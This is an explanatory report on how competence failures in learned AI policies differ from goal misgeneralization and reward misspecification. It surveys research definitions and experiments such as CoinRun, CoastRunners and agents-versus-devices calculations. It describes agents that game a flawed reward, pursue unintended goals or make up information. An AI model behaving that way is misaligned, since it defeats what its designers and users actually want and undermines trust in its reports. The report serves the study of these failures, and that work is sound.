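# Competence failures in learned AI policies, and how they differ from pursuing the wrong objective

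## Policies, rewards and the ways an agent can go wrong

A competence failure occurs when an artificial agent gets a bad result because it cannot do the task. For example, a robot arm drops a cup because it grips badly, or a game-playing program dies because it never learned to time a jump. AI safety researchers care about these failures partly for their own sake and partly because they contrast with failures in which an agent skillfully pursues an objective its designers did not intend. The two kinds of failure may produce similar scores, but they need different fixes. Telling them apart takes some vocabulary from machine learning, the practice of building systems that learn from data or experience.

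### What an agent learns

An agent here is any system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts on them. It learns a policy, which is a rule that maps observations to actions. The policy often gives probabilities instead of a single action, and π(a|s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state (situation) s. In most current systems the policy is a neural network, and learning means adjusting the network's numerical parameters.

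Reinforcement learning does this by trial. After an action the agent receives a number, the reward, which the designers have set up so that good outcomes score high. The return adds up the rewards from some moment onwards, usually counting later ones for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. In an example from the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), γ is 0.99. An agent that earns a single reward of 1 after 15 steps has a return of 0.86, and one that needs 17 steps has a return of 0.84, so reaching the reward sooner gives a slightly higher return. Because each run depends partly on chance, training aims to maximize the expected return, which is the average over all the runs that the policy might produce.

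One common family of methods, described in the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), adjusts the policy's parameters directly. The policy acts for a while, then the algorithm estimates which small change to the parameters would raise the expected return and takes a step in that direction. The update is θ ← θ + α∇V(θ), where θ stands for the parameters, V(θ) for the expected return and α for the size of the step. The estimate weights each recorded run by the reward it earned, so whatever the agent did in its high-scoring runs becomes more likely.

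Imitation learning trains a policy on demonstrations, usually from people, and needs no reward. Designers adjust the policy until it does what the demonstrator did in the same situations.

Language models fit the same description. In *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), the state is the prompt plus the text written so far, an action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the policy is the set of probabilities the model assigns to the possible tokens. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) uses "model" and "policy" interchangeably. Developers first train a language model to predict human writing, which is close to imitation, and then commonly apply reinforcement learning, often with a second model that scores the answers. A language model becomes an agent when developers also let its output trigger actions outside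 the conversation, such as querying a database or editing a file.

Whatever the training method, a policy learns from a particular set of situations, such as certain mazes, roads or prompts. These situations, and how often each occurs, make up the training distribution. Training doesn't check the policy on situations that never came up, but a neural network will still return some action, sensible or not, for every input. A distribution shift is a difference between the situations in training and the ones the agent now meets. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, allow for two kinds of shift, in what the agent observes and in how the world responds to its actions.

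Distribution shift is a problem because training rarely singles out one policy. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) explain in *Goal Misgeneralization* that two settings of a network's parameters can score equally well on everything in training and still behave differently on new inputs. Which one training produces depends on the kinds of rule the network learns most readily and on chance factors such as its random starting values.

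### Four sources of a bad result

When an agent performs badly, the cause may be the reward, the goal the policy learned, the policy's lack of skill, or chance.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016) describes the standard case of a faulty reward. OpenAI researchers trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people take the aim to be finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, and the researchers assumed that the score would reflect this. But the game gives points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets repeatedly, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. Although it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and drove the wrong way up the track, it scored on average 20 percent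 more than human players.

The CoastRunners agent did not lack skill. DeepMind (2020), Google's AI laboratory, explains the case through reward shaping, the practice of rewarding an agent for steps along the way because a single reward at the finish is hard to learn from. These extra rewards can change which policy is best, unless they take a special form (roughly, one in which a lap that ends where it began earns no reward in total). In CoastRunners, the points made circling the best policy, so a better driver would have circled more effectively. This is objective misspecification, in which the reward or instruction does not capture what the designers want. The remedies that Clark and Amodei suggested all address the objective, for instance by having the agent imitate people, most of whom would try to finish the race, or by adding human feedback on its runs.

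An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward, a failure called goal misgeneralization. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game with enemies and obstacles, in which touching the coin earned 10 points and everything else earned nothing. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran capably to the end of the level.

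The boat in CoastRunners and the agent in CoinRun both capably do something nobody asked for, but they have different faults. A policy that earned the highest possible reward in every situation would fetch the coin wherever it was, as CoinRun's designers wanted, but in CoastRunners it would still circle. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the CoinRun failure without changing the reward, by placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels. More varied race courses would have done little to correct the boat, because it would have kept circling wherever that earned the most reward.

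Competence failure differs from both. Shah and colleagues took an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order in a three-dimensional world and flipped its view upside down. The agent got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. The reward had not changed, and the agent was not reaching some other goal instead.

Language-model agents also have competence failures. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) classifies more than 3,600 failed runs. Its tool-use category includes agents that never make the necessary call, typically because they keep exploring the database's structure or the code until they run out of steps. A separate alignment category covers runs in which the agent pursued the wrong objective or made information up. Fabrication is harder to classify than this category suggests, since an agent may invent a figure precisely because it could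 not find the real one.

An agent can also fail through bad luck. In the general model that *Reinforcement Learning* sets out, the next state of the world depends on random noise as well as the agent's action, and the agent's observations may be noisy or partial. If the best possible policy for a task succeeds nine times in ten, its occasional failures don't show a fault in the policy. Bad luck of this kind affects performance, which is what the system does on a given occasion, without reflecting a lack of competence, which is its underlying ability. For language-model agents, bad luck often means an outage. *AgentRx* (2026), a method for diagnosing their failures, has a category for timeouts, refused connections and unavailable services, and its checklist has the user rule these out before blaming several other causes. An outage can still expose a lack of competence, since a more competent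 agent might have waited a minute and tried again.

### Where the split came from

Safety researchers were sorting failures by their source before most of these distinctions had names. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) listed five research problems about accidents and grouped them partly by whether the problem came from a wrong objective function. This grouping separates bad rewards from other sources of failure, but it doesn't distinguish a policy's goals from its abilities.

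Paul Christiano, a co-author of that paper, distinguished motives from competence two years later in a short essay, *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018). Christiano calls an AI aligned with a person when it is trying to do what that person wants, and compares it to a human assistant who is trying their best. Such an assistant may misunderstand an instruction or fail to see that an action has a harmful side effect. Teaching them more would make them a better assistant but no more aligned, because alignment is about motives, "not about their knowledge or ability". In Christiano's example, an assistant is still aligned if they buy apples because they think the person likes them, when the person in fact prefers oranges.

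Readers came to describe this as a split between motivation and competence, in which developers first build a system that is trying to help and then make it good enough to succeed. Some objected that the split makes urgent problems, such as helping people understand their own values or protecting those values from manipulation, sound less pressing by treating them as matters of competence. Christiano had already conceded that the definition was very imprecise, since nobody knew quite how to apply "trying" to a machine. It looked like a mistake to equate what a system is trying to do with what its training rewarded, because evolution selected humans for reproductive success and humans mostly want other things. By the time of an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano was calling the narrow idea "intent alignment".

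Researchers still use these terms inconsistently. *AgentRx* classifies an agent that misunderstands what the user wants, and so pursues the wrong objective, under "intent–plan misalignment". Christiano would have called the same agent aligned but mistaken. Christiano's classification seems more useful, at least when the agent would drop its plan if corrected, because its problem is a lack of understanding.

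In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) considered networks that themselves search for plans that score well on some internal objective. They distinguished the problem of matching the training objective to what the programmers intend, which they called outer alignment, from the problem of matching the network's own objective to the training objective, which they called inner alignment. They also noted that a system's capabilities might carry over to new situations while its objective did not.

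Vladimir Mikulik, another of the paper's authors, followed up on that remark in *2-D Robustness* (2019). Engineers usually treat robustness, or how well a system keeps working in unfamiliar conditions, as a single quantity. Mikulik proposed two axes, one for capabilities and one for alignment with the training objective. In this view, more robustness is not always a gain, because a system whose capabilities hold up in unfamiliar conditions may use them to pursue a bad objective.

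The axes give four combinations, and a maze example from Hubinger and colleagues illustrates two of them. An agent learns to reach doors, and during training every door is red. It then enters mazes where the doors are blue and some red objects are not doors. If both its skill and its objective carry over, it walks to the blue door. If its skill carries over but its objective does not, it navigates just as well but goes to a red object.

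A commenter on *2-D Robustness* gave robots that plan by search as an example of agents with the right objective but a missing skill. The planner uses a reward that the designers write by hand, but in new surroundings the robot often scores poorly because the search cannot find a good plan. Many such planners start with a rough path and improve it in small steps, and on a hard task even a halfway decent first path is difficult to find. This planner is not a learned policy, but the example is unusually clear because anyone can read the reward and see that it is right.

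The last cell, with neither competence nor the right objective, might hold a maze agent that is drawn to red things and cannot get round a corner. It is doubtful that such an agent has a goal in any useful sense. Christiano raised a similar doubt about very low capabilities, suggesting that it may be meaningless to ask whether an assistant is aligned with the person it works for if it cannot recognise that person.

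Mikulik admitted that the scheme's two axes had no obvious measure, whereas a single scale of robustness can be measured by how far the score drops between familiar and unfamiliar situations. The grid is therefore useful for arranging cases one already understands, but it gives no procedure for placing new ones.

Hubinger (2020), in *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, later called the two properties "objective robustness" and "capability robustness". He defined capability robustness as performing well, even in unfamiliar conditions, on the system's behavioural objective, the goal that best explains what it does. Langosco and colleagues first wrote of "objective robustness failure", then switched to Shah and colleagues' term "goal misgeneralization", which became the usual name. More recently, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether the most capable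 language models will fail by systematically pursuing unintended goals or by behaving incoherently.

Failures of skill have no single agreed name. Langosco and colleagues use "capability generalization failure", Shah and colleagues use "capability misgeneralization", and those who follow Hubinger's terminology use "capability robustness failure". All three terms assume a distribution shift. From here on, this report uses the broader term "competence failure", which also covers an agent that never acquired the skill and fails in the situations it trained on.

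## Failing at a goal and capably pursuing another one

Mikulik's grid lacks a way to classify new failures, which two later definitions are meant to supply. Langosco and colleagues look only at what a policy does, and judge whether a goal explains its path better than a set of reflexes would. Shah and colleagues also consider what the policy could do with a little more training. Both definitions classify the clearest examples the same way, but they can give different results for an agent that misses its target because it doesn't recognise it.

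### Agents and devices

Langosco and colleagues took their measure from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018), which turned an idea of the philosopher Daniel Dennett into a calculation. Dennett had observed that some systems are easiest to predict from their mechanics, and others by treating them as if they wanted something. Newton's laws predict the curved path of a falling stone, whereas "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain the curve. The Go program AlphaGo is easier to predict from a goal. A mechanical description of its policy network is a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts its moves well, even though the network only reacts to the board. A thermostat is a borderline case because its rule and its goal are about equally simple to describe.

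Orseau and colleagues call a system an agent if the goal description does better, and a device if a direct rule from inputs to outputs does better. To compare them, one takes a trajectory τ, the record of what the policy observed and did in one run, and works out how probable it would be under each kind of description. Nobody knows beforehand which goal or which rule to try, so the calculation averages over many:

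p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) · η(R), summed over candidate goals R

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) · η(d), summed over candidate devices d

Here η is the weight that each candidate has before anyone sees the path. Such a weighted average is called a mixture. If agent and device start at even odds, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the policy is an agent:

P(agent | τ) = p_agent(τ) / (p_agent(τ) + p_device(τ))

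Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization as a case where the policy's reward in the new environment is low and p_agent(τ) is greater than the device mixture, p_device(τ), on average over the paths the policy takes there. If the reward is low but p_device(τ) is greater on average, they count the case as a competence failure.

Orseau ran the calculation on a grid of 20 by 20 squares with four possible moves. Each accessible square was a candidate goal. An agent takes the best step towards its goal some or most of the time and otherwise errs. The calculation averages over all error rates, so a system that errs often can still count as an agent. A device is a lookup table that picks a move according to the kind of square in front of it, also with some errors.

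The team did not train a policy for this test. They generated four types of path by rule, with these results:

| Path | −ln p_agent | −ln p_device | P(agent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest route to the goal, which is where it was in training | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Shortest route to the old goal square, after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Stuck: random moves from an unfamiliar start | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
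| Shortest route to the goal, wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The stuck path imitates a policy that has memorised a single route. From an unfamiliar start, it moves at random for 50 steps unless it crosses the memorised route, which it then follows to the goal.

The likelihood columns hold negative natural logarithms, so a smaller number means a better explanation. The stuck path scores 69 under the device mixture and 72 under the agent mixture, which makes it e³, or about 20, times as probable under the device mixture. The probability of an agent is then 1/(1 + e³), or 0.047. The published figure of 0.0674 corresponds to a difference of about 2.63 rather than 3, which could be because both scores are rounded to whole numbers. For the misgeneralizing path, the agent mixture's score is lower by 15.9. The odds of an agent are therefore about eight million to one, a probability too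 close to 1 to distinguish from it at the table's four decimal places.

In the top two rows, the same policy walks to the same square, and only the location of the real goal differs. So the reward distinguishes success from goal misgeneralization, and the mixtures distinguish goal misgeneralization from incapacity.

The stuck policy's result is weaker than it looks, because the device mixture predicts the path only about as well as blind guessing would. Choosing evenly among four moves gives any particular 50-step path a negative log-likelihood of 50 × ln 4, or 69.3. Orseau and colleagues had a similar result for a random walk of 100 steps, with negative log-likelihoods of 141.64 for the device mixture and 144.11 for the agent mixture, and a 0.92 probability of a device. Both mixtures predict such a path poorly, and the agent mixture does slightly worse.

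The measure much more firmly classifies a system that walks until it meets a wall and then turns right as a device, scoring it 20.09 as a device and 45.55 as an agent. Nothing has gone wrong with this system, so "device" covers orderly reflexes as well as flailing. If such a reflex earned a good reward in training but none in a new place, Langosco's scheme would count it as a capability failure, even though the policy still behaves as it always did.

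The verdict also depends on which candidate goals are considered. One of Orseau's paths heads for a magenta balloon and then switches to a green one. When the candidates included only agents with a single fixed goal, the device mixture won with a score of 64.49 against the agents' 92.14 (lower is better). When agents could change goals, their score fell to 30.30 and the verdict reversed. Langosco and colleagues left out goal-switching. They concede that choosing useful weights for the candidate goals is generally hard, and that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments.

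### The CoinRun experiment

"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" computes the mixtures only for the grid. For CoinRun, it proposes a goal that would explain the agent's observed behaviour and tests that explanation with further experiments. The agents trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels with the coin beside the right-hand wall, and were then tested with the coin at a random reachable place.

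"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" reports two outcomes separately. A run was a capability failure if the agent died or got stuck before reaching either the coin or the end of the level, and goal misgeneralization if the agent missed the coin but reached the end. The deaths and stuck runs come from levels like those used in training, and the missed coins from levels where the coin had moved, so the two rates cannot be added together. A low death rate shows that the agent was competent on levels like those it trained on. It probably stayed competent when the coin moved, since the enemies and obstacles were unchanged, but the death rate does not measure this.

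Their remedy of placing the coin at random in 2 percent of training levels worked better still at larger shares.

An agent that ignores coins will still bump into some, so Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an agent would touch a coin it couldn't see. Even the agent that had never trained with a moved coin ran past the coin somewhat less often than this baseline implied. In a similar comparison in a follow-up paper, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50 percent. When Shah and colleagues replicated the experiment, making the coin invisible hardly changed the agent's reward. Most of the coins this agent collects are therefore ones it runs into by chance.

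The follow-up also shows the standard agent at the end of a level, jumping against the right-hand wall indefinitely while the coin lies in view behind the agent. Langosco counts this run as goal misgeneralization because the agent had reached the end, though anyone who saw only the jumping would call the agent stuck. In their slides, Langosco and colleagues compare this with a capability failure that they produced in the same game by changing the contrast of the image the agent receives.

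An agent that always runs to the right-hand end of a level might be heading right or heading for the wall. Its training method produces two parts that can be examined separately, an actor that chooses the moves and a critic that guides the actor's learning by estimating the reward still to come. On 950 images from various stages of a level, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. Langosco and colleagues then built levels with an end wall that the agent could walk through. The agent reached the wall in 114 runs and continued through it every time. In a typical run, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, where the coin had usually been in training.

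The actor had learned to move right and the critic to value the wall, but neither had learned that the coin was the goal. The critic doesn't choose moves after training, and a behavioural objective is defined only by the path the agent takes, so this agent's objective is "move right". Establishing this required a specially built level.

### What the agent could have done instead

Shah and colleagues wanted a definition that would also cover systems trained without reinforcement learning. They call a model capable of a task in some setting if a little tuning would get it to do the task well there, compared with learning the task from scratch. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it already does well at that goal without any tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs in a test setting when:

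- the model has the capabilities needed to achieve the intended goal;
- its behaviour is not consistent with that goal; and
- its behaviour is consistent with some other goal.

The paper's running example is the sphere-visiting agent that got stuck when its view was flipped. In training, an expert bot often accompanied the agent and visited the spheres in the right order. The agent learned to follow the bot and to remember the order after the bot had gone. It received a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one, and it could observe its past rewards.

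Shah and colleagues also tested the agent without flipping its view, replacing the expert with an "anti-expert" that always took a wrong order. The agent followed it skilfully round the obstacles, collected repeated penalties and scored far worse than a random policy. This time it did something difficult well, and "follow your partner" describes its behaviour closely. By contrast, the agent's failure with a flipped view is a competence failure under either definition.

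Langosco's definition does not require that the model be able to achieve the intended goal. Shah and colleagues add this requirement because they would count a model's inability to pursue the intended goal as a capability failure, even if the model competently did something else. They illustrate the distinction with a toy assistant that books flights for a customer, Alice. The assistant scores each flight by its cost, its number of stops and whether it flies at night, and learns how to weight these from Alice's past bookings. Alice prefers cheap daytime flights and above all wants to avoid stops. Her few past choices also fit a set of weights under which she likes expensive night flights, and an assistant that learns those weights may book the worst flight on offer. This is goal misgeneralization, because changing the three weights would be enough to make the assistant book the best flight.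 If Alice had instead wanted the trip with the fewest daytime flights, the assistant would have failed for lack of a capability. It has no feature that counts daytime flights, so no choice of weights would make it find that trip.

One of their language-model examples clearly meets the requirement. They gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples in which a computer asks for the values of two unknown variables and then evaluates an expression. When they asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, it first asked what 6 was. When they told it 6, it answered 8. It could evidently do the sum, but it had learned to ask a question first.

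The sphere agent is a less clear case. To succeed beside an anti-expert, it would have to detect the penalties, stop following, and find the right order by trial and error. Shah and colleagues point out that detecting the penalties should be straightforward in principle, since the agent can observe its rewards. But the capabilities they list for it are traversing the environment and imitating another agent, and neither is exploration. A little tuning might well bring out exploration, but without evidence of that, their running example fits Langosco's definition more securely than their own.

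### A coin the agent does not recognise

Langosco and colleagues introduce goal misgeneralization with the example of an agent that "might not recognize the coin when it is positioned elsewhere" and so navigates capably to the wrong place. This sounds like a failure of perception, and perception is a skill. Taken literally, it would mean that the network cannot tell a coin in the middle of a level from the scenery.

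The reward is low and the path looks purposeful, so this is still goal misgeneralization under Langosco's definition, provided that "reach the right-hand end" explains the path better than a reflex such as "keep right and jump when something is in the way". That comparison uses only the path and the lists of candidate goals and devices, not what the network can perceive.

Under Shah's definition, whether the agent's failure counts as goal misgeneralization depends on whether a little tuning would get it to the coin. If the network would have to learn from scratch what a coin looks like, the agent may lack a capability that the intended goal requires, which would make the case a competence failure. Another agent that sees the coin but ignores it could take the same route on every level and count as a case of goal misgeneralization. Shah's definition can separate these two cases because it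 considers how the policy would respond to further training, while the other definition considers only the path.

There is some evidence that the real CoinRun agent does not detect the coin. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained a helper policy that decided at each step whether to let the agent act or hand over to an expert. One version of the helper, which received the screen image, called the expert in 11.4 percent of steps when a coin was present and never when there was none. Another version received only the agent's internal features, from the second-to-last layer of its network. It called the expert in 6.1 percent of steps with a coin and 13.4 percent without, and tended to do so near ledges, whether or not there was a coin. If those features had registered the coin, this version would probably have used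 that information, as the first version did. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features do not capture the coin's existence.

This evidence is indirect. A late layer may have dropped information that earlier layers still hold. The standard agent also does slightly better than the baseline in *CoinRun*, so the coin may have some effect on the agent.

Even if the agent can't detect the coin, it may still count as capable under Shah and colleagues' definition, and they do classify CoinRun as goal misgeneralization. The agent already runs, jumps and dodges, so learning to spot coins would probably take far less than the 200 million steps of its original training. That tuning would be quick compared with learning the whole game from scratch, but not compared with learning to spot coins, since the agent would have to learn that skill in full. The success of the 2 percent remedy doesn't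 settle whether the agent is capable in this sense, because Langosco and colleagues trained those agents with some moved coins from the start, and the definition concerns an agent that has already learned without them.

A test of intention runs into the same difficulty. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proposes, roughly, that an agent intended an outcome if it would have behaved differently had the outcome been guaranteed anyway. The standard CoinRun agent does not change its behaviour when the coin is guaranteed, so by this test it did not intend to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places stops heading for the end of the level if the coin is directly in front of it, so it did intend to get the coin. But an agent that could not tell it had been given the coin would carry on as before, just like an agent that did not care, so the test can show that the coin was not guiding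 the behaviour but cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

Researchers have also applied the term "goal misgeneralization" to what look like mistakes of perception. In *Interpretability in Action*, Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024) studied an agent that plays the building game Minecraft. If a villager in brown clothes stands still under green leaves, the agent mistakes the villager for a tree trunk and punches it to death. They use the term for this behavior, but the agent appears to be pursuing wood, a sensible goal in Minecraft, and to have misidentified what is in front of it.

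A similar mistake occurs in a maze game that Langosco and colleagues built, in which the agent earns rewards by opening chests and needs a key for each one. They trained it in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, then tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless, which is a good example of pursuing a wrong goal. Occasionally, it also spent the rest of a run trying to collect the keys in its inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen. This behavior combined an excessive preference for keys with a failure to distinguish a key in the maze from a picture of one the agent already held.

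"Competence failure" seems the more useful name when better perception would correct the behaviour, because it points to what needs fixing. The choice of name matters less in practice for CoinRun, since an agent trained with varied coin positions would learn both to notice coins and to go after them.

Some faults may involve both goals and capabilities. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies agents that propose their own targets and then estimate whether they can reach them. An agent that misjudges feasibility may pursue a bad target, which looks like a problem with its goals. But judging feasibility is also a matter of capability, because the agent must understand whether and how it could reach the target. The paper therefore treats Langosco's split as two dimensions of behaviour and argues that better feasibility estimates would reduce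 both kinds of failure.

### Later definitions

Broad accounts still use the moved coin as the standard case of goal misgeneralization. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses it as its example and describes goal misgeneralization as a model drawing incorrect general lessons from its training data. Taken literally, that description would also cover the agent that cannot recognise the coin, along with many ordinary competence failures. Technical papers are more exact and have tightened different parts of the original definitions.

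Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) give the strictest definition in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a theoretical paper on training AI systems to report their beliefs honestly. They require an agent's policy to be optimal for the training objective U on all the training distributions, but optimal for some other objective and very suboptimal for U on the new distributions. They note that such a failure is not just one of capability, because the agent remains capable in the new setting. However, the agent only needs to be capable of pursuing the other objective. The definition drops Shah and colleagues' extra condition that the agent could still achieve U in the new setting.

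Friedl and colleagues also assume that an agent is never mistaken about what it observes. Whether this allows for an agent that fails to recognise the coin depends on what counts as an observation. If the agent observes pixels, it can observe them correctly and still not recognise the coin, and its run to the end of the level can count as goal misgeneralization. If it observes the coin's position directly, the assumption rules this case out. Requiring an optimal policy makes sense in a proof, but hardly any trained agent would qualify, since even a CoinRun agent that only occasionally dies on a training level is not optimal.

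Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, define the situations that allow the failure. Their example is a mouse in a maze where the cheese is usually in the top-left corner. A level is "non-distinguishing" if every policy that is best at reaching the corner is also best at reaching the cheese. It is "distinguishing" if some policy that is best at reaching the corner scores more than a set amount C below the best possible score for reaching the cheese. The dangerous distribution shift occurs when the share of distinguishing levels is close to zero in training (α) and close to one in deployment (β).

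They prove that if training only gets within ε of the best possible score, on a scale from 0 to 1, and α is no larger than ε, training may produce a policy that pursues the corner in deployment and does badly at reaching the cheese. Langosco's remedy corresponds roughly to an α of 0.02. An agent that ignored every moved coin would have lost at most 2 percent of its possible reward, so training evidently responded to a loss that small.

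Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume in their main theory that the policy observes the whole level, so a mouse can always find out where the cheese is. In their experiments, they also checked how well the policies scored on the proxy goal, to rule out any that were merely incapable.

Neither Langosco's definition nor Shah's specifies how low a reward must be to count as a failure. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy call Langosco's definition "semi-formal" for this reason in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026). They note that Shah and colleagues set no reference value either, although they show a random policy's score for comparison in two examples. Marklund and colleagues propose measuring an agent against the baseline value, which is the return expected if nobody deploys an agent. They use this to define catastrophes, but it would also sort cases of goal misgeneralization. In CoinRun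 the baseline is presumably zero, since no coin gets collected without a player, and an agent that runs past the coin also scores zero. The sphere agent that follows its anti-expert scores well below zero, so it does worse than no agent.

Goal-directedness is the remaining term that needs a precise definition. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, test for it without lists of devices. They trained 108 agents to fetch coloured shapes in small mazes, some for one kind of object and some for two kinds in succession. They then tested each agent in mazes containing two objects, with 100 runs for each of 276 pairs, and recorded which object it reached first, or whether it reached neither within 200 steps. For each agent, they fitted a score for every object and predicted that the agent would choose the higher-scoring object more often.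 The prediction was right 89.73 percent of the time for pairs held out of the fitting.

The agents' choices among unfamiliar pairs were therefore mostly consistent with a ranking, although training had not required this. These simple counts of outcomes are good evidence of coherent pursuit. The count of runs that reached neither object is a less clear measure of incompetence, because some of those agents may have got lost in the maze, while others may have been able to reach both objects but had no tendency to approach either.

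## What it is for a policy to have a competence

Distinguishing an agent that can't reach an object from one that can but doesn't requires an account of what it means to have an ability without using it. Researchers have proposed two accounts that suit neural networks. Under the first, a model has an ability if it would succeed when it tried. Under the second, it has the ability if a little more training would make it succeed. Both build on an older distinction from linguistics.

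### What a system knows and what it does

In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of their language, from performance, their actual use of it. People make false starts, change plan in mid-sentence and break rules they know well. Chomsky therefore described an ideal speaker who never forgets, slips or gets distracted. Only that speaker's performance would directly reflect their competence.

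One of Chomsky's examples contains the phrase "the man who the boy who the students recognized pointed out". Most readers stumble over it, but it is grammatical. It means that the students recognized a boy, and the boy pointed out a man. Each clause interrupts another, so the reader has to keep more unfinished clauses in mind than their memory can hold. A reader with a pencil can work out the meaning, which suggests that they already knew the grammar.

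Chomsky doubted that any practical test could define competence. He held that competence is the system of rules a speaker has mastered, not a set of habits or dispositions to respond, and that behaviour gives evidence about those rules. The two accounts for neural networks are less demanding, since both define an ability by what a system would do in certain conditions.

Psychologists use the distinction between competence and performance to compare minds that differ in other ways. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know the toys would fall, but they stare longer at an object floating without support than at one resting on a surface. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, concludes that babies know about gravity but don't show it in their natural behaviour, perhaps because of poor motor control. Chimpanzees may lack the vocal tract for English,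 so researchers raised a chimpanzee named Nim among people and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the syntax, which makes it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

The same method works on machines. Image classifiers have to pick from a fixed list of labels, and some confidently give certain patterns of noise the seemingly bizarre label "crossword puzzle". When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from such labels, the people agreed with the machines more often than chance. Other failures remain when people and machines have the same choices. Kim and colleagues trained nine networks to judge whether two shapes were the same, and all scored at or near chance, although they easily learned to judge whether two objects were touching. Firestone treats this as a real difference in ability because people and networks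 had the same two labels to choose from.

A system can perform well without competence, or perform badly despite having it. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, illustrate this with two students. One who cheats may pass a test without the knowledge it is meant to measure, and one who is anxious may fail despite having that knowledge. They define performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets some standard of success, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. These definitions avoid the word "knowledge", which some people would reserve for humans.

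They argue that researchers apply the distinction to language models almost only when the models score well, as with the cheating student. Researchers look for a trick behind a good score, but take a bad score to mean that the model lacks the ability. For example, Lakretz and colleagues (2022) found that people beat language models at matching verbs to their subjects in nested sentences, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. When Lampinen (2023) added a few examples to the models' prompts, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

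*The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* similarly complains that critics scrutinise the machine's performance but hardly question the human performance they compare it with. That complaint now seems too broad. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* includes Firestone's distinction in its survey of advice for evaluators. In safety testing, where underestimating a model is dangerous, it is now widely accepted that a failed test does not prove an ability absent, as Mahran (2026) observes in *What Lies Beyond Perception*. The complaint applies better to Langosco's definition of a capability failure, which counts a low reward and an aimless path against the agent's abilities, regardless of what obstructed the agent.

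### Succeeding when it tries

Harding and Sharadin (2024) begin *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* with a view that they think most machine-learning researchers hold, which is that a model can do something if it does so reliably under some conditions.

For Harding and Sharadin, "the model" means only the network with its particular parameters. The wording of the prompt and the method of picking words from the network's probabilities are part of the conditions. An evaluator may therefore try many prompts, and failure with one doesn't count against the model if it succeeds with another. Reliability means success across a range of instances. A program that picked every word at random would eventually answer any question correctly, but nobody would credit it with the ability to do so.

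This simple view correctly classifies the anxious student but not the cheat. Harding and Sharadin imagine Kevin, who has to tell genuine Ming vases from forgeries. He might get every one right because he has seen these vases before and memorised the labels, or because he sorts them by wear and the forgeries happen to be the worn ones. A language model can succeed by a similar accident. If a user tells it to answer 57 whatever the question and then asks for 23 + 34, it can give the right answer without adding.

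They therefore add a condition about trying. A model can do X if there are conditions in which, reliably, whenever its output is best explained as directed at X, it succeeds at X. One can write this as a probability, with B for the conditions and k for the degree of reliability that the task demands. The model can do X if, for some B,

P(it succeeds at X | its output is directed at X, B) ≥ k

"Trying" here implies nothing about a will or an inner effort. Harding and Sharadin propose a test of behaviour with two parts:

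- If the evaluator changes something that matters to the task, the output should change.
- If the evaluator changes something that doesn't matter to the task, the output should stay the same.

A model that is adding 23 and 34 should give a different answer when 24 replaces 23, and the same answer when the question is reworded to ask for "the sum of" the numbers. A model told to say 57 fails the first part of this test. A model told to pick a random number between 50 and 60 fails the second, since its answer will probably change when the question is reworded. The evaluator discards the outputs that fail the test and counts successes among the rest. The evidence gets weaker as the evaluator discards more outputs.

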